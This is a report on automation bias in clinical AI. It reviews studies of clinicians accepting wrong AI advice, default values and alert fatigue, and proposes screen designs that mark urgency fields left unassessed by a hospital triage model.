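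The Nottingham study was a small pilot, and the readers always worked without AI first. A second comparison gave a weaker result. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses for every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not.

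The 38.8% shows that doctors often make the same mistake as the AI without any help from it. If an experiment counted only agreement with wrong advice, the advice would seem responsible for all 55.8%. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Overall, the assistant helped. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of the others.

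If the nurses behaved like the Nottingham readers, they would miss about 1.5 of the two or three urgent letters a day that receive a default of "routine", compared with about 0.7 if they read the same letters without any recommendation. However, a blank field is not quite the same as working without AI. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, described earlier, missed more treatments when the AI withheld a prediction than when they had no AI.

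### Which errors people notice

How easily people catch an error depends on what they have to do to see it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. On each screen, participants saw the original table and the supposed AI figure, and were asked whether the figure was correct.

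| Error in the figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or made-up number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that broke one of the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

Participants could find the first two errors by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to understand and apply one of the rules shown at the bottom of every screen. In the hospital, a wrong date of birth is like the first two errors, because the nurse can compare it with the letter. A wrong urgency level is more like the third. No single line in the letter contradicts the word "routine", so the nurse has to weigh the whole letter against the hospital's criteria.

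Participants also spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). The errors apparently did not slow them down, so the hospital should not expect a placeholder to make a nurse pause.

Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others, including fewer wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. At the hospital, a nurse has the same incentive to approve if approving takes one click but changing anything means choosing a category and writing a reason. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but participants who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures.

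Telling nurses to open the letter may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which participants knew that a model was usually but not always right. In one, they read the model's long answers to difficult questions and then researched the questions online. Their confidence in the answers rose, even when the answers were wrong. A nurse who has already seen "routine" might similarly read letter 412 for signs that it is routine.

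The other experiment tested a possible remedy. Its 192 participants discussed questions with a model that had answered 75% of them correctly. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong but not their accuracy overall. The experiment used questions chosen to be hard for people without specialist knowledge, so a triage nurse should be better able to notice a wrong answer.

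The format of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format. The table shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong.

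| Format | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Whether the explanation was correct made much less difference than the format. This is worrying for the hospital because it suggests people don't use the reason field mainly to test the recommendation.

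However, the radiologists rejected about seven in ten wrong diagnoses that came with little or no explanation, the format closest to the hospital's one-line reason. This was a much better result than in the mammogram experiments. The comparison between formats is less certain than one would expect from the number of radiologists, because the model was wrong on only five, seven and four of the 20 cases in the three formats. The cases also differed between formats, so the list may simply have included some particularly tempting mistakes.

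### Evidence that doctors keep their own judgment

Doctors can also ignore good advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done far better if they had adopted its answers.

The best evidence against copying comes from a trial with real patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot at two medical centres in western China. The chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent about 15 seconds on each report.

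If the specialists had copied the reports, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. The researchers tried to tell the two sets apart statistically and did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference in any of the five parts of the notes they compared, including diagnosis and treatment plans.

This makes it unlikely that the specialists copied the chatbot wholesale, but it is weak evidence about how they respond to advice that is rarely wrong. The researchers did not plant any errors, and when the chatbot was right, a specialist who copied it would have written much the same note as one who reasoned independently. The specialists' diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of the cases the researchers checked. They disagreed in only a few percent, and in the rest the specialist left the diagnosis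 blank. If 2.5% of the reports had contained a default and every specialist had accepted it, the change in the notes would probably have been too small for this test to detect.

The specialists also spoke with each patient for about three minutes, so they had information that did not come from the chatbot. The nurse has an equivalent source in the letter, but has to open it first.

### Reasons without content

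The reason field for letter 412 reads "no concerning features identified". Psychologists call information "placebic" when it has the form of a reason but adds nothing.

The term comes from a well-known experiment at a library copying machine. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more.

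| Reason the experimenter gave | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it had no effect when the favour was large, apparently because people paid attention once agreeing would inconvenience them. Approving "routine" is like granting the small favour, because it takes the nurse almost no effort and any harm from a mistake falls on the patient.

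In a second experiment, the researchers mailed physicians in Manhattan a pointless questionnaire that asked, for example, whether libraries or parks were more enjoyable. When the cover letter had a form the researchers thought physicians were used to, 11 of 20 returned the questionnaire. When the form was unusual, 6 of 19 did. People chosen at random from the phone book did not show this pattern. The default for letter 412 also has a familiar form, because it fills the same three fields as every other record.

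These results are less reliable than their fame suggests. The groups at the copying machine had only 15 to 25 people, and an experimenter who knew the hypotheses ran half the sessions. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes further copying-machine studies. The two that tried to reproduce the original result, with 42 and 96 people, failed. People in these studies were also less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait", so they were evidently listening to the reason.

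### Empty explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the copying-machine experiment to software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another real ones, and a third empty ones, such as a request for personal details "because the algorithm takes them into account".

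Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. Only two people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones.

The difference in salads could be luck, because with such small groups chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as four to none about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One included a promise of "the best result with the recommendation", and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them more than the form of the sentence did.

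The hospital's default reason is reassuring in the same way, so it may persuade people more than a truly empty reason such as "urgency assigned by the system".

Eiband and colleagues suggest that an empty explanation might be a useful placeholder until a system has enough information to give a real explanation. That may be harmless in a nutrition app, but in the hospital it would raise the nurse's trust in the cases that no model had assessed.

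A larger experiment found a much smaller effect on behaviour. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw an AI's predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but both groups switched to its answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them.

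Participants committed to an answer before they saw the prediction, which may have made them harder to sway than the nurse at the hospital, who sees "routine" before forming a judgment.

Poor explanations can also reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image-recognition system when its explanations made little sense to them. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that plan from stored beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. The researchers speculate that the explanations were too long or too complex.

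These findings fit together reasonably well if people react to how an explanation looks. They would then be put off by strange or tiresome explanations and accept short, sensible ones. Programmers will naturally write that second kind when they need a default reason.

### From wrong advice to placeholders

Several features of a default should make a nurse more likely to accept it than the wrong advice in these experiments.

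The value "routine" is plausible because most letters are routine, so a nurse who approves it without much thought is usually right. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they lacked prior knowledge. A triage nurse knows a lot about medicine but nothing about the patient before opening the letter.

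The nurse's system is also mostly reliable. If 2.5% of letters receive a default, the nurse sees 39 model outputs for every placeholder. By contrast, the AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in 47% of the Nottingham cases and in half of the recommendations that the misled group in Pakistan could consult. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told about and the accuracy they observe. Months of good recommendations should therefore make the nurse more trusting than the participants in a short experiment. Beck and colleagues' results point the other way, since participants who saw three wrong figures at the start behaved no differently afterwards, but three figures are very little experience compared with thousands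 of letters.

A default also contains nothing specific to check. If a model misreads letter 412 and writes "tension headache, no visual symptoms", the nurse can find the blurred vision in the letter and see that the model was wrong. The default "No concerning features identified" mentions no symptom, so the nurse has no particular part of the letter to check.

Repetition is the most likely giveaway, because the fallback code writes the same words and the same 0.5 every time. How reliably the wording identifies a default depends on how often the model uses it too. If the model never writes "no concerning features identified", every record with that phrase is a default. If the model writes it for 50 of the 975 letters it assesses each day, only 25 of the 75 records with that phrase are defaults. The hospital can use its own records to count how often the model writes the phrase.

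The nurse would still have to notice the repetition. If five nurses share the 1,000 letters, each sees about five defaults a day, scattered among 200 records. Spillner and colleagues' participants had only ten explanations to compare, and just one of the 23 who commented on them mentioned that they contradicted one another. None pointed out that some explanations cited information the AI could not have had, such as the singer's delivery. Nurses would probably notice quickly during an outage, when dozens of identical records appear in a row, but they might conclude that the model tends to use stock phrases, rather than that no model had assessed the letters.

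The experiments give only a broad range for *q*, the chance that a nurse approves a wrong default. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists followed between 25% and 80% of wrong diagnoses, depending on the format. The Nottingham readers missed 61% of the cancers that the AI missed, and Beck and colleagues' participants accepted 69% of the figures that broke a definition. The earlier assumption that nurses catch half of the wrong defaults lies within this range.

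The hospital's place in the range doesn't change the choice between a default and a manual read. Even if *q* is only 0.25, the earlier formula gives a limit of 4.8% for the same reading time and loss, and a default of "routine" is wrong about twice that often. A lower *q* does reduce the number of patients affected. If 2.5 urgent letters receive the default on an average day, nurses would approve about two of them a day if *q* is 0.8 and one every day or two if it is 0.25.

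## What hospital records and alerts show about default values

Medical professionals have long signed off on values that software filled in. Ordering systems fill in doses and times, and reporting software fills in normal findings.

### Defaults in drug orders

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the usual dose, the next standard time for giving it and a stop date are often already filled in. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects error reports from hospitals, studied errors involving these defaults. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, analysts led by Erin Sparnon began with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, selected the 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed that 324 of them concerned defaults in electronic health record software.

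Of those 324 events, 200 involved a wrong time, 71 a wrong dose and 28 an order that the software stopped automatically when it should have continued. For 168 events, the report also indicated where the wrong value came from. These were the commonest sources:

| Source of the wrong value | Events |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed a default that did not suit the patient | 128 |
| The software overwrote a value the user had entered | 19 |
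| The user left part of the order blank, and the software filled it in | 16 |

The last row most resembles letter 412, because a gap triggered the default. The middle row resembles the code fence case in the broken-output test, where the software had a correct "urgent" and replaced it with "routine".

The first row matches the nurse's case less closely. A doctor writing an order has a patient in mind and usually knows that the dose on the screen is only a starting point, whereas the nurse takes "routine" to be a judgment already made about the letter. If doctors overlook defaults they could recognise as such, a nurse who mistakes one for advice is unlikely to do better.

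News reports differ on how much harm these events caused. HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores "default value" EHR errors* mentions two harmed patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Finds EHR Errors Related to Default Values Could Affect Patient Safety* (2013) attributes "unsafe conditions or prolonged hospitalization" to 3% of events. The Authority reported 314 errors without harm, six unsafe conditions that harmed nobody, and four patients with temporary harm.

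Two of the four patients needed treatment. One received a default dose of muscle relaxant that was higher than the doctor intended, and the other received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous dose. The other two patients needed hospital care or a longer stay. *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* (2013) reprints the reports on them.

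In the first case, the software gave an antibiotic order a 48-hour stop time. Nobody renewed the order, so it dropped off the patient's drug list, and the patient went without antibiotics until someone called the doctor about a fever of 102.3°F (39.1°C). In the second, the default order for a nasal spray had a box ticked to show that respiratory therapists would give it, but therapists at this hospital did not give that drug. The nurses believed the box because it looked like a colleague's decision, much as the default for letter 412 looks like a model's. The patient missed five doses before a doctor asked why the sodium level kept rising.

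These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody counted the orders in which a default was right. Rishi Agrawal, a pediatrician interviewed for the same article, says the study also did not count the errors that the ordering systems prevented. Staff can report only what they notice, so a default that everyone mistakes for a real decision is the least likely to appear in the data. The analysts' search would also miss a report that described the problem without using the word "default".

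The low share of harmful events calls for similar caution. A dose given at the wrong hour is often harmless and easy to trace. But if the patient in letter 412 lost sight in one eye two weeks later, someone would have to search the technical log to connect the loss with a length limit.

The Authority advised hospitals to check whether their software lets users easily distinguish data that a user entered from data that the system entered. The nurse's screen does not make this distinction easy. The Authority also recommended regular reviews of defaults, because nine reports described a default that no longer matched clinical practice. Agrawal's hospital goes further and preselects no drugs, so a doctor has to select each one.

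### Prefilled radiology reports

Many radiologists dictate into a template prefilled with sentences describing normal findings, and change the ones that do not fit. If prefilled text were dangerous in itself, these reports should contain more errors than reports dictated from scratch.

Prefilled templates alone apparently don't change the error rate in radiology reports or the time it takes to dictate them. That finding comes from a 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues, one of two by the group among the 63 studies that Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021) reviewed in *Structured reporting in radiology*. The other, from 2014, compared 311 reports from the earlier study with 644 that radiologists wrote after the whole department had adopted carefully built templates. Two radiologists checked the text of each report against the recording of the dictation.

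| Reports with at least one | Earlier reports | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Error other than grammar | 33% | 26% |
| Omission that changed the meaning of a phrase or sentence | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Template sentence that contradicted the dictation | 3.9% | 0.8% |

The last row shows defaults that ended up in a report even though they contradicted what the radiologist had dictated. The new templates cut these by about four-fifths, to 0.8%, which would still be eight reports in every thousand.

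The department spent 18 months on the templates and kept only the statements needed for a diagnosis, according to AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*, which covers an early presentation of the results. While some kinds of error became rarer, nonsense errors rose from 0.05 to 0.4 per report, though a reader is more likely to spot a meaningless phrase than a fluent sentence that is false.

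These results look much better than Pennsylvania's, but the two do not really conflict, because the Authority collected failures while Hawkins and colleagues drew reports at random. Only random sampling can show how common errors are. For the radiologists, the prefilled text was a draft of their own conclusion. They also had two advantages over the nurse, since they had the images to interpret and could recognise the template's standard sentences.

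Comparing the report's text with the dictation also could not detect a default statement that the radiologist never checked. Suppose a template contains "the kidneys are normal" and the radiologist never looks at the kidneys. The dictation does not mention them, so nothing contradicts the template, and the report counts as correct. That sentence would be the nearest equivalent to the default for letter 412. Nobel and colleagues rate the evidence on structured reporting as low overall, and neither of the Hawkins studies was a randomized trial.

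MacDonald's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* discusses a case in which doctors' notes contained identical examinations from the fifth to the tenth day of a patient's hospital stay, because the software had filled them in from the previous note. Each included the phrase "moves all extremities", but on the ninth day a nurse recorded that the patient could not move either leg. The patient was not scanned again until the thirteenth day, when the scan showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. Despite emergency surgery, the patient was still almost completely paralysed below the level of the neck injury six months later.

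One case is not enough to establish that the copied sentence caused the delay, and the nurse wrote that the team knew about the legs. But the record contained both the correct observation and the false one, and the false one appeared in the doctors' own notes every day.

### Missing measurements in risk scores

Doctors also use software that calculates a patient's risk from facts about them. When a fact is missing, the software can fill in a placeholder (the normal value or the average for all patients) or estimate the value from other information about the patient.

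Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, compared these approaches for a formula that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The formula starts at 0.12 and adds or subtracts the following:

| Fact about the patient | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Each year of age | −0.017 |
| Female | +0.36 |
| Smokes | −0.50 |
| Earlier nausea after surgery, or motion sickness | +0.60 |
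| Abdominal or middle ear surgery | +0.48 |
| Inhaled anesthetic | +0.35 |
| Goes home the same day | −1.16 |

The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Take a 40-year-old woman who does not smoke, was sick after an earlier operation, and is staying in hospital for abdominal surgery with an inhaled anesthetic. Her score is 0.12 − 0.68 + 0.36 + 0.60 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 1.23, which gives a risk of 77%.

Now suppose her history and the type of surgery are missing when the software calculates the risk. If it treats both as "no", it drops 0.60 and 0.48 from the score, leaving 0.15.

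| How the software handles the two gaps | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps: both facts known | 1.23 | 77% |
| Assumes "no" for both | 0.15 | 54% |
| Uses averages | 0.41 | 60% |
| Estimates from other facts about her | 0.77 | 68% |

The averages are based on 16% of patients having the riskier surgery, as in the data Kappen and colleagues used to update the formula, and 30% having the relevant history. For the last row, suppose her surgeon is a gynecologist, so the software estimates an 80% chance of abdominal surgery, and her other details lead it to estimate a 40% chance of the history. A hospital that gives an additional preventive drug when the risk exceeds 65% will give it to her only if the software has the facts or estimates them well.

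Assuming "no" can raise a score. Smokers are less prone to this kind of nausea, so treating a smoker as a non-smoker overstates the risk. For most tests of how ill someone is, though, an abnormal result means more danger, so assuming a normal result can only lower a sick patient's score. Healthy patients' scores don't change, so all the errors fall on the people the calculator is supposed to find. A default of "routine" has the same bias.

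Such gaps are common. In a later group of 3,822 patients, Kappen and colleagues found that any record of earlier nausea was missing for 30% and the type of surgery for 7%. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* that nobody could fill these gaps on the spot because the software calculated the risk during anesthesia, when the patient could no longer answer questions. The type of surgery was often available only as free text, so the researchers estimated it partly from the surgeon's specialty. When the specialty was also missing, the operating room predicted it very well. They recommend this kind of estimate over leaving the information out or using an average.

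Hospitals often cannot follow that advice. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* (Sun, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a calculator that uses 13 facts to identify emergency patients with acute heart failure who can safely go home. More than 30% of patients lacked at least one of the 13 when the doctor had to decide. Treating a missing value as normal would raise the chance of sending a sick patient home. Yet Sun and colleagues report that the better estimation methods are hard to run in record systems, so only simple ones such as averages have reached clinical practice.

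Their own solution leaves missing values blank. The software switches to a version of the formula that uses only the available values, with their weights adjusted to make up for the missing ones. For example, if two measurements tend to rise together and one is missing, the other takes on part of its weight. In simulations, this worked about as well as estimating the missing values.

The comparison with AI outputs is weakest here because the calculator lacks an input, whereas the model produced no output for letter 412. The 54% in the example is too low, but it still reflects five facts about the patient, while the word "routine" on letter 412 reflects none. A better estimate of the letter's urgency would require reading it, which the model failed to finish doing.

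### Warnings that people dismiss

The hospital could attach a warning to every letter that the model did not assess. Hospitals have tried warnings on a huge scale, most often for drugs that may interact. The doctor enters an order, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published figures and found an override rate of 79.8%. An earlier review of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%. Rates in the individual studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the difference is not surprising.

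The usual explanation is alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention because they see too many irrelevant warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. It also notes that these systems have been associated with up to 81% fewer medication errors in hospital wards, so a high override rate does not mean the alerts are useless.

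It does not prove fatigue either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. They argue that tired users would dismiss all kinds of alert at similar rates. If people wrongly dismiss one kind more often than others, that alert may be badly designed, or they may misjudge its importance. They propose measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline.

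Many overrides are correct. HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* reports on research led by Karen Nanji in which clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and about half of those overrides were appropriate. Some alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that warned physicians about unverified medications if they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part.

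Data on a more specific alert suggest that doctors can be selective about which warnings they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% (37 of 949) otherwise. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. If so, they were paying attention to the alerts, even if their reasoning was mistaken.

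Override rates can also be low for ordinary medication alerts. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* describes 46,212 alerts from Saudi Arabia, of which physicians overrode between 22% and 29%, depending on the type of visit.

The first lesson for the hospital is to warn nurses rarely. At the rates in Verma's data, warning them about every letter whose first assessment attempt failed would produce about 240 warnings a day, nearly all for letters the model later assessed. Warnings would fall to about 25 a day if they covered only letters without a model judgment.

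Nurses could start to ignore even those 25 warnings. Unlike many drug alerts, a warning that the model did not assess a letter is always true if the software works. But if the screen still displays "routine" beside the warning, that value will be right for nine letters out of ten, so ignoring the warning will usually do no harm. Doctors learn to dismiss interaction alerts through much the same experience.

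Override rates for drug alerts are weak evidence of how nurses would treat a blank urgency field, because the tasks differ. A doctor who overrides an alert goes back to an existing order, but a nurse who dismisses a warning beside a blank field still has to choose a category, and can do that sensibly only by reading the letter. O'Sullivan and colleagues' review also provides little evidence about the effect on patients, since only five of its 44 studies measured clinical outcomes.

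### Alerts that silently stop

An alert can also fail to appear when it should. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In one, the record system was supposed to remind doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid gland. The reminder stopped after someone changed the drug's internal identifier in another system (Miliard, *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*). The rule still checked for the old identifier.

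Wright and colleagues also surveyed physicians who oversee information systems at other hospitals about similar faults. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had seen at least one, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The sample is small, and people who have had trouble may be more willing to respond. The researchers concluded that malfunctions often last a long time and that alerts that fail to appear are particularly hard to detect.

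Later work suggests that the problem extended beyond Boston. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) collected 68 cases from 14 US sites and found similar patterns across organizations and record systems. Common causes included updated codes, software upgrades and moving rules between computing environments.

Another cause is a rule that handles the data incorrectly. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults related to how a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alarms, and others stopped alerts that should have appeared. A common mistake was to include routes, such as creams or eye drops, that deliver little of the drug to the rest of the body. A reminder to start a medicine could then fail to appear because the rule counted a skin cream as the same treatment.

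People may also take a missing alert as good news. A doctor who sees no thyroid reminder cannot tell whether the test is up to date or the rule is broken, though the test is usually up to date. These studies documented the faults but did not measure what doctors concluded when no alert appeared. Better evidence comes from the Nottingham experiment, in which readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them.

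The hospital's own warning could fail in the same way. Suppose the software displays "not assessed" whenever the origin is "absent", and a programmer later renames that origin "missing" without updating the display rule. The warning would disappear. If the same update also restored an old drop-down list that displays "Routine" for empty fields, letter 412 would look just as it did before the fix. The nurses would be worse off than before, because they now expect unassessed letters to carry a warning.

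The hospital should count the warnings that reach the screen and compare them with the failures in the technical log. The researchers found some of the 68 faults in a similar way, through changes in how often alerts appeared. A sudden drop in warnings is suspicious even without the log. If the hospital normally has 25 warnings a day and failures are independent, a day with none is practically impossible. If it normally has nine, a day with none would happen by chance about once in 8,000 days.

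A better model could also reduce the count to zero. The auditor can tell the two explanations apart by rerunning the broken-output test after every update and checking that the warning still appears on the nurse's screen. Neither the count nor the test will reveal filler that the model itself writes.

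## Showing the mark to the overseer

The hospital's database now records that letter 412 has no urgency level, and why. The record helps the patient only if it changes what the nurse does, which depends largely on how the screen displays it.

### Six displays, from weakest to strongest

The weakest display is a note in a log. To find it, the nurse would have to suspect letter 412, leave the booking screen and look up the letter's number in a technical system, which a nurse is unlikely to do when the record looks complete. A note visible only in a details panel is nearly as weak, because the nurse has no reason to open the panel. The log is still useful to an auditor who counts failures later.

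A small badge, such as a "D" for "default" beside the word "Routine", puts the information on the screen, but the nurse still has to notice it, remember what it means, and open the letter. If nurses manage these steps 80%, 90% and 80% of the time, they complete all three for only 58% of the marked letters. Temporary staff will probably do worse, since they may not know what "D" stands for. The badge can also disappear when someone exports the list to a spreadsheet.

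A greyed-out value is harder to overlook but easy to misread. Some programs use grey text for an example the user should replace, and others use it for a setting the user cannot change, so a nurse could take a grey "Routine" as settled. The word also stays in view while the nurse reads the letter, which may bias the nurse's judgment.

When a blank with a reason replaces the value, the nurse has to supply a value instead of agreeing with one already there. But people can take a blank as good news, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have done. A busy nurse might also skip the blank row, intending to come back to it.

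With a separate queue, the nurse sees only unassessed letters and knows to assess each one rather than check a recommendation. Queues mostly fail because people neglect them. If nobody is responsible for this one, a letter added on Friday afternoon may wait until Monday, and the patient in letter 412 could lose sight in that time. The main screen should therefore show how many letters are waiting and how old the oldest one is, and the system should alert a supervisor when a letter has waited too long.

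The strongest display is a block, which stops the software from booking the patient until the nurse enters an urgency level. There is no "approve" button, so choosing "routine" takes as many clicks as choosing "urgent". This is an advantage because participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer figures when rejecting one meant extra work. But a block only guarantees that the nurse enters something, and a nurse with 60 letters left can pick "routine" in two seconds without reading any of the four pages.

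The programmer can make that less likely by showing the letter on the same screen and starting with no option selected. The software can also record how long the letter was open, so an auditor can find entries made too quickly for anyone to have read it. In an outage, a block on all 1,000 letters would stop booking, so the hospital would still need the emergency ordering described earlier, based on the family doctor's own rating.

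The hospital can combine these displays. For urgency, it should use a blank with a reason, a queue and a block. A "preset" badge is enough for the patient's choice of reminders by text message or post, where filling in a default took less work than a manual read.

Given how often doctors override drug alerts, the screen should mark only values that require the nurse to do something different. A repaired value keeps the model's meaning, so the nurse would treat it like any other recommendation. The database records that the value was repaired, but the nurse does not need to see this.

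### The new screen for letter 412

The nurse now sees this:

| Letter | Urgency | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | Routine | Knee osteoarthritis, no signs of inflammation | 0.86 |
| 412 | *Choose after reading the letter* | The model gave no usable answer because its text was cut off. | |
| 413 | Semi-urgent | Recurrent gout, poorly controlled on current treatment | 0.74 |

The hospital labels these letters "not assessed", and the queue can show that label as a heading above them. The confidence field is empty because a 0 would suggest that a model had reached a very uncertain conclusion.

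The sentence describes what happened to the output without implying anything about the patient. Several shorter phrases would be worse. "No result" could look like a negative finding, "low confidence" implies that the model made a judgment, and "pending" might lead the nurse to wait for an answer that will never come.

Letter 640, the cover sheet without its attachment, needs different wording, such as "The model found no clinical information. Check for a missing attachment."

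The order of the list can also mislead. The software places unassessed letters near the top as a precaution, so a nurse who knows that the list runs from most to least urgent may infer that the model rated letter 412 urgent. The heading also helps with this, because it gives the real reason for the letter's position.

### Evidence that visible cues help

A recent trial suggests that a visible cue can improve how doctors use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for each case, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

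The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light. A registry entry of the same name on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes the planned colours. Three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light:

| Light | Average confidence |
|---|---|
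| Red | Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the similar trial in Pakistan described earlier, planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points. The cues may therefore offset about half of the drop caused by wrong advice, although the two trials used different physicians and the interval is wide. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result can't show which one helped.

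The trial supports showing nurses an on-screen cue, but it did not test marks on placeholders. Every case included a real model recommendation, and the traffic light showed how likely that recommendation was to be right. A placeholder mark shows that there is no recommendation.

If the hospital put a traffic light beside the old default for letter 412, the three rating models would probably turn it red because of the blurred vision. For a letter about a sprained ankle, they would probably agree with "routine" and turn the light green. The nurse would then see an endorsement of a value that the fallback code had inserted without any assessment. The rating models would also have to read the letter, so the hospital could ask one of them for a recommendation instead.

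A placeholder mark might work better than a traffic light because it is more definite. A physician who sees an orange light still has to decide how much to doubt the advice, whereas "the model gave no usable answer" means there is no advice to judge. But half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the cues were often useful. The hospital's nurses would need the mark for only about one letter in 40, over months of work, and a single session can't show whether they would keep paying attention to it.

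### Deciding before seeing the advice

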